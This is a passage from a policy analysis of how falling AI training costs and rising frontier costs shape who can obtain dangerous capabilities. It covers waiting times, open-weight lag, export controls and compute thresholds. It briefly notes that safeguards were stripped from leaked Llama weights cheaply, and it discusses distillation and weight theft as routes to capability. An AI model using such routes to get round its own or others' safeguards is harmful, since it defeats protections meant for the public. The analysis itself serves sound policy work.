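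Development budgets rise in both industries, but AI developers largely avoid the loop that Kirkpatrick and Pugh described, because they release new models every few months and can improve them in small steps. Rivalry and expected revenue still push their budgets up.

### Which uses reward rank?

AI is a tournament good, meaning its value depends on being better than what rivals have, only for uses in which someone is working against the user or the first to succeed takes most of the reward. Frontline fighter aircraft are a tournament good for nearly all their buyers, because almost every buyer is preparing to meet an enemy's aircraft.

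| Use | What decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking or defending software with many undiscovered flaws | Rank | Each side gains from finding what the other missed |
| Research on better AI | Rank | The newest model speeds up work on the next |
| Controlling aircraft in combat against other AI systems | Rank | Beating the opponent is the purpose |
| Translation, summaries and routine office work | Threshold | Nobody loses when a competitor's translation improves |
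| Recognising vehicles from a small drone | Threshold | A small model can do it, until the enemy adapts |
| Proving that a library cannot crash | Threshold | A correct proof doesn't improve with a better model |
| Defending well-maintained software | Doubtful | Depends on whether fixes outpace new flaws |
| Defence against drone swarms | Doubtful | Depends on whether defenders can fill the airspace |
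| Drug discovery | Doubtful | The patent goes to whoever finds the drug first |
| Software and services that compete for customers | Doubtful | Customers may compare each product with the best one |

In drug discovery, the value of having the best model depends on whether other companies are searching for the same molecule. If several are, the one whose model finds it a month earlier gets the patent, so the best model is worth its price. For a rare disease that nobody else is studying, a model only needs to be good enough to find a useful molecule, and the best one may be a waste of money.

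Commercial software is the most important unclear case because it accounts for so much spending on AI. A company's booking system works equally well whatever its rivals use. But if a rival uses a better model to add features faster, customers come to expect those features, and the standard for a good-enough model rises with the frontier. How much of the market behaves this way is unknown. OpenAI's decision to sell a nearly equal model for a fifth of the price suggests that it expects many customers to accept a model that isn't the best.

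## What does each pattern imply for the spread of dangerous AI?

People who want to do harm with AI, like ordinary customers, do not all need the best model. Someone who wants to make a known poison gains little from a better model once an existing one gives correct instructions. A spy agency trying to break into a well-defended network needs a model at least as good as the defenders', because it has to find flaws that their models missed. The falling price of a given capability therefore determines how soon the poisoner can act, while the agency's prospects depend more on the rising cost of frontier models.

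### How long until a group can afford a dangerous model?

Take a harm that needs only a fixed level of capability. Suppose that training a model good enough costs *C* today, and that this cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. A group with a budget of *B* can afford the model after

*T* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *g*

years. If the model costs $1 billion and the group has $10 million, the cost has to fall a hundredfold. That takes 4.2 years at threefold a year and 2.6 years at sixfold.

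| Yearly fall in cost | Years until a $1 billion model costs $10 million |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 |
| 9-fold | 2.1 |
| 50-fold | 1.2 |

Doubling the rate from threefold to sixfold brings the date forward by 1.6 years, but doubling it again to twelvefold brings it forward by only another eight or nine months. Misjudging the budget by a factor of ten moves the date by 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate.

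Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the sixfold rate by placing 179 models on a single capability scale, based on their scores on 38 benchmarks. To measure how much capability extra computation adds, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta had trained each family with the same methods. They attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. On their scale, better methods added 0.297 units a year, while multiplying computation by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 units. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying computation by *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 5.9.

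The result depends heavily on which Llama family Ho and colleagues used. The first family implies that the computation needed falls fivefold a year, Llama 2 implies fourfold, and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, an estimate they distrust. With statistical error, the range is 1-fold, meaning no fall, to 50-fold. The group with $10 million would wait 14 months if the yearly fall were 50-fold, and indefinitely if there were none.

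The sixfold rate also measures computation, not dollars. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the sixfold rate becomes about ninefold in dollars and the threefold rate about 4.5-fold, which shortens the waits to 2.1 and 3.1 years.

Many forecasters use the threefold rate, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them are repeating one estimate, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold estimate but uses threefold to be cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study.

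A small group's costs might fall more slowly than any of these figures, because the best methods are often secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI explained in 2019 how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4. The formula also counts only a successful final training run, but a beginner would need skilled staff and waste money on failed runs. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, and distillation is probably a follower's best way to save money.

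### Why followers catch up and still trail

Cheaper training helps rich developers as well as poor ones. Pilz and colleagues show how the access effect and the performance effect work together by imagining a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and a group with very little money.

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reach today, and the investor has $1 billion to spend, the company $100 million and the small group $10 million. If costs fall threefold a year, the access effect puts the capability within the company's reach after 2.1 years and the small group's after 4.2. By the time the small group can reach it, the performance effect lets the investor's $1 billion buy what would have cost $100 billion at the start, and the investor may well have found a more dangerous capability.

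If all three budgets stay the same, the small group stays 4.2 years behind. Leaders have been raising their budgets, however, which changes the calculation. Let the leader's spending grow by a factor of *h* each year. The best model of a year ago cost *h* times less than today's when it was new, and it has since become *g* times cheaper to match. A follower whose budget is *r* times smaller than the leader's is therefore behind by

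ln *r* / ln(*g* × *h*)

years. With costs falling threefold a year and the leader's spending growing 3.5-fold, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget is about two years behind. If the group's budget doesn't grow, *r* rises every year, and the group falls behind by about another half a year each year. After five years it trails by 4.6 years, although it can now build models that were beyond it before. Rising frontier cost widens the gap between this group and the leader without delaying any given capability.

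The leader's advantage shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software for reading handwritten digits, which was over 99 percent accurate by the early 2000s. If a dangerous capability reaches such a ceiling, defenders can no longer rely on having a better model, and the outcome depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Pilz and colleagues worry most about biology, because even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design.

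Some potentially dangerous models never needed expensive computation to train. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only 10²⁰ operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak would do that in about 70 hours, which costs $140 at $2 an hour. The data and expertise cost far more, but no one needs to wait for cheaper computation to train a model like this one.

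### Can enforcement keep up?

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a "critical period" between a leading developer's discovery of a capability and its wide spread. Governments can use this time to prepare defences, or try to lengthen it by controlling who gets the capability.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, examines how long such controls can last. In its model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and their number further exceeds the limit the authorities will tolerate. Restraining those above that limit may eventually take more than the authorities can sustain, so controls can weaken even if policy never changes.

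Suppose, as an invented example, that five actors would pay today's price for a capability, and that the number of willing actors doubles whenever the price halves. If the price falls threefold a year, there will be 15 such actors after one year, 45 after two and 135 after three. If watching each actor costs $10 million a year and the authorities have $1 billion a year, they can watch 100 actors, and there will be more than that after about 2.7 years.

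Export controls that made the capability ten times more expensive would cut the number of willing actors to a tenth, but that number would still triple every year, and the money would last 4.8 years. Cheaper enforcement could make the money last 5.5 years without any export controls, if the cost of watching grew only with the square root of the number of actors, perhaps because the authorities checked a few cloud companies instead of every customer.

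Sytsma also concludes that export controls and similar tools delay the spread of dangerous AI for a limited time, and he recommends enforcement whose cost grows slowly with the number of actors. He doesn't consider failure inevitable, because it requires several conditions to hold at once and policy can change some of them. His framework is stylised and gives no dates.

The most doubtful assumption in my example is that demand keeps growing as the price falls, and it probably fails for the worst harms. Few groups want to cause a pandemic, however cheap it becomes. If only 20 such groups exist, the authorities in the example can afford to watch them all indefinitely, provided they can identify them.

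Sytsma advises using the time gained to control the other inputs needed to cause harm, since those may stay scarce after the models have spread. For a biological weapon, they might include laboratory equipment and custom-made DNA. With better checks on DNA orders, an attacker would also need more help from a model, so one that was good enough before might no longer be.

### Two forecasts

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates when AI will spread. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) examines how long a rich developer's advantage can last. Both papers start from nearly the same rates.

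| | Scharre, 2024 | Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Yearly gain from better methods | 2.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Growth in the leaders' spending | About 2.4-fold a year, then slowing | 3.6-fold a year |
| Forecast for the leaders | A few rich developers keep their lead | The lead peaks and then shrinks |
| Forecast for everyone else | A model costing $1.5 billion in 2026 costs $2 million to match by 2031 | Strong models become as common as computers |

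Scharre estimated that training GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2022, and projected that matching it would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. He expected rising costs to leave only a handful of developers at the frontier. If only major governments could pay those costs, the United States, China and the European Union might be the only ones left.

His forecast for the frontier was somewhat too high. If the trend of early 2024 continued, the largest training run of 2026 would cost $1.5 billion, but the highest estimates in July 2026 were still in the hundreds of millions. His alternative projection, in which spending growth slows, fits better, with costs of $220 million in 2024 and $1.2 billion in 2027.

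Scharre also considered a country that could buy no chips better than those of 2020. He calculated that matching a $1.5 billion model of 2026 would cost it over $10 billion at first, but that better methods alone would cut this to about $50 million by 2030. At his own rate of improvement in methods, 2.7-fold a year, the cost in 2030 would be about $200 million. It would fall to $50 million by then only if the country also got the better chips that he assumes it can't buy. Without them, the cost would reach $50 million more than a year later.

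Scharre still concluded that such a country would trail the frontier by only two to three years. Chinese developers, whom American export controls were meant to hold back, have stayed much closer than that. He assumed the controls would work perfectly, though he acknowledged that China had already bought many advanced chips, that smugglers were reportedly bringing in more, and that Chinese researchers could rent computing power abroad. He also calculated only the cost of training a model from scratch.

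Gundlach and colleagues measure a model's quality by its loss, or how badly it predicts text. They use the formula

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × (computation)^(−0.155).

No amount of computation can push the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in computation closes about 30 percent of the remaining gap. The table applies these rates to a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year and a developer whose budget never grows, both starting with equal budgets.

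| Years since their budgets were equal | Leader's advantage in computation | Gap in loss, as a share of the starting distance to the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 14 percent |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 24 percent |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 10 percent |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years. After that, both developers are so close to the floor that even an enormous advantage in computation makes little difference. For models with seven billion parameters, which were among the best in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues expect the widest gap around 2027. With an older formula for how loss falls, the gap is widest after about ten years instead.

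A small difference in loss can still mean a large difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues note that in contests, one side can look for situations the other handles badly, so a slight advantage may decide who wins. Newer training methods that reward good results rather than imitation of text could also keep the leaders ahead. Among actual models, Gundlach and colleagues found that the test scores of cheap models came closer to those of the best, but the gap for models of a fixed size seemed to be constant or growing.

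The forecasts therefore disagree mainly about how much a large advantage in computation matters. If causing a harm takes only a fixed level of capability, both imply that the cost of training a model with that capability will stop small groups for a few years at most. Most of these groups could get such a model sooner without training it themselves.

### Getting a model without training it

A small group can wait until some developer publishes the weights of a good enough model. The developer's budget then replaces the group's in the formula, so the wait is much shorter.

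Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag is longer for some dangerous skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

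Open models may be further behind than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, but an attacker needs it to work on unpublished problems.

Even a lag of ten months is far shorter than the 4.2 years that the small group would need to afford its own training run. The lag also seems to have shortened. Scharre reported that open equivalents appeared 14 months after GPT-3 and seven months after GPT-3.5, though he compared individual models, while Epoch AI calculated an average.

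Followers are closer to the leader than their budgets alone would predict. In 2025 Z.ai spent about an eleventh as much as Anthropic on computing for research and training. If costs fall threefold and the leader's spending doubles each year, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's budget should be 16 months behind. If costs fall ninefold and spending grows fourfold, it should be eight months behind, still longer than the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured in cyber capabilities. This is a rough check, because it compares 2025 budgets with a 2026 model and because Anthropic's research money also pays for many projects that don't lead to a better model.

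Imitation could explain much of the difference. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to three Chinese developers had 2,000 tokens of output at $25 per million tokens, they would have cost about $800,000 in total. A developer still has to train its own model on the answers, and that model learns less about dangerous subjects if the original model refuses to discuss them. But the developer avoids many of the experiments that the leader had to pay for.

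People who obtain a leaked model avoid the cost of training it. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, and people can remove the safeguards built into them. Scharre reports that producing an "uncensored" version of the later Llama 2 took 19 hours of training and little money.

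Theft could also give someone the best model immediately, rather than one that only matches last year's best. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and perhaps major terrorist groups to try it. The frontier cost and the fixed-capability price can't be used to predict when a theft will succeed, because that depends on the developer's security. Cheaper training does make theft easier in one way, since it lets more developers build models with a dangerous capability, and a thief can target the developer with the worst security.

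### When only the best will do

A group that needs to outperform a well-equipped opponent has to keep up with a frontier whose cost is rising, as states have had to do with weapons. It can't wait for an older capability to become cheap.

Some small states responded to rising weapons costs by giving up whole classes of equipment. Denmark retired its last submarines in 2004, and New Zealand disbanded its fighter force in 2001. Neither country faced an immediate threat, which made both decisions easier. Other states stopped designing the best weapons but went on buying them, as Norway did with the F-35. By the mid-2020s only the United States, China and Russia had put stealth fighters of their own design into service, while dozens of air forces flew older types. Fewer states remained at the frontier as the older technology spread.

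The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how a military innovation spreads depends on both its financial cost and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive, and navies need years of practice to operate them well, so few have managed it. Suicide bombing is cheap, but it suited new groups better than older ones with established habits and members.

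On this argument, AI that finds software flaws should spread quickly among attackers. Business customers have already paid for much of its development, and a small criminal gang has few procedures to change. A hospital may have the same model and still take months to install the fixes it recommends. Defenders therefore face more organisational work than attackers, so a given level of capability is more dangerous than a comparison of the two sides' models would suggest.

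Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's 2019 article *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* explains why a rich state can struggle to copy a weapon even with stolen designs. Modern weapons have become so complex that much of the knowledge needed to build them exists only in the experience of engineers and firms. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleship, the Dreadnought, within a few years. China has had much more trouble matching American jet engines and stealth aircraft.

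That argument applies to building AI models but not to copying them. Someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still needs the skill to make its blades, but someone who steals a model's weights can use the model at once if they have enough chips. Having the weights doesn't give the thief the knowledge to train the next model, so a thief without a strong research team falls behind again when the leader releases a better one. The thief can still keep the stolen model, so theft can permanently spread the capabilities it already has.

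Someone who can't build or steal the best model may still be able to rent it. That is much easier than buying an advanced fighter jet, because developers sell the public access to their leading models for a few dollars a task. Whether a dangerous user can do so depends on the developer's safeguards and on who may open an account.

### What do limits on access achieve?

By limiting Mythos to selected firms, Anthropic gave them a head start over anyone who could download a model. The head start was at most three or four months, judging by how soon the open-weight Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack, but it was longer for harder attacks, which Kimi K3 still couldn't complete. It helps the public only if the firms use it to find and fix flaws and others install the fixes.

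Limits on chips work by raising the cost of computation. Scharre estimated that by 2027 a country confined to older chips would pay about ten times as much as its rivals for a training run. For a fixed level of capability, that tenfold difference delays the country by 2.1 years if costs fall threefold a year, or by 1.3 years if they fall sixfold. The delay is longer if the difference keeps growing, as it would if rivals' chips improved and the country's did not.

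The same penalty matters much more in a contest for rank. In the Tullock contest with *r* = 1, a rival that pays ten times as much for computation has only a one-in-eleven chance of winning for as long as the penalty lasts. Chip controls are therefore better suited to keeping a rival state from having the best AI than to keeping a dangerous capability from everyone else.

Export controls also have to cover rented chips. In 2024 Scharre noted that American controls did not stop Chinese researchers from using foreign cloud providers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule will slow Chinese developers more if they depend on computing power than if they can replace it with distillation, so the lag of their open-weight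 models is a reasonable measure of its effect.

Regulators who set thresholds for training computation have to choose whether to track the cost of a given amount of computation or the cost of a given level of performance. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Scharre projected that a run of that size would cost $155 million in 2024 and still about $30 million in 2029 if chips were the only thing to improve. If training methods improved too, matching the performance of a 2024 model of that size would cost about $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028, and would take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also fell below the order's threshold.

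A compute threshold meant to cover the newest models may have to rise as frontier training runs grow, but one meant to cover a particular danger has to fall every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches the same conclusion for inspectors, who would have to monitor more and more chips over time or a very large number from the start.

### Which cost should a forecast use?

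| Harm | What should drive the forecast | Error from using the wrong cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on making a known biological or chemical weapon | Fixed-capability price, and the delay before someone publishes a good enough model | Frontier cost makes the danger seem confined to a few rich developers after it has spread |
| Breaking into systems whose owners have not installed available fixes | Fixed-capability price of running a model | Frontier cost overstates how much money an attacker needs |
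| Finding new flaws in well-defended software | Frontier cost, and how long each lead lasts | Falling prices make last year's model look more useful to an attacker than it is |
| Combat between the autonomous weapons of rival states | Frontier cost | Falling prices suggest that many small states could compete with the largest |
| Using AI to pull ahead in AI research | Frontier cost, including experiments | Cheap equals of older models make the race look closer than it is |
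| Misuse of a stolen or leaked frontier model | The developer's security | Either cost puts the date too late |
| Misuse of a small specialised model | Access to data, materials and expertise | Either cost suggests a price barrier that hardly exists |
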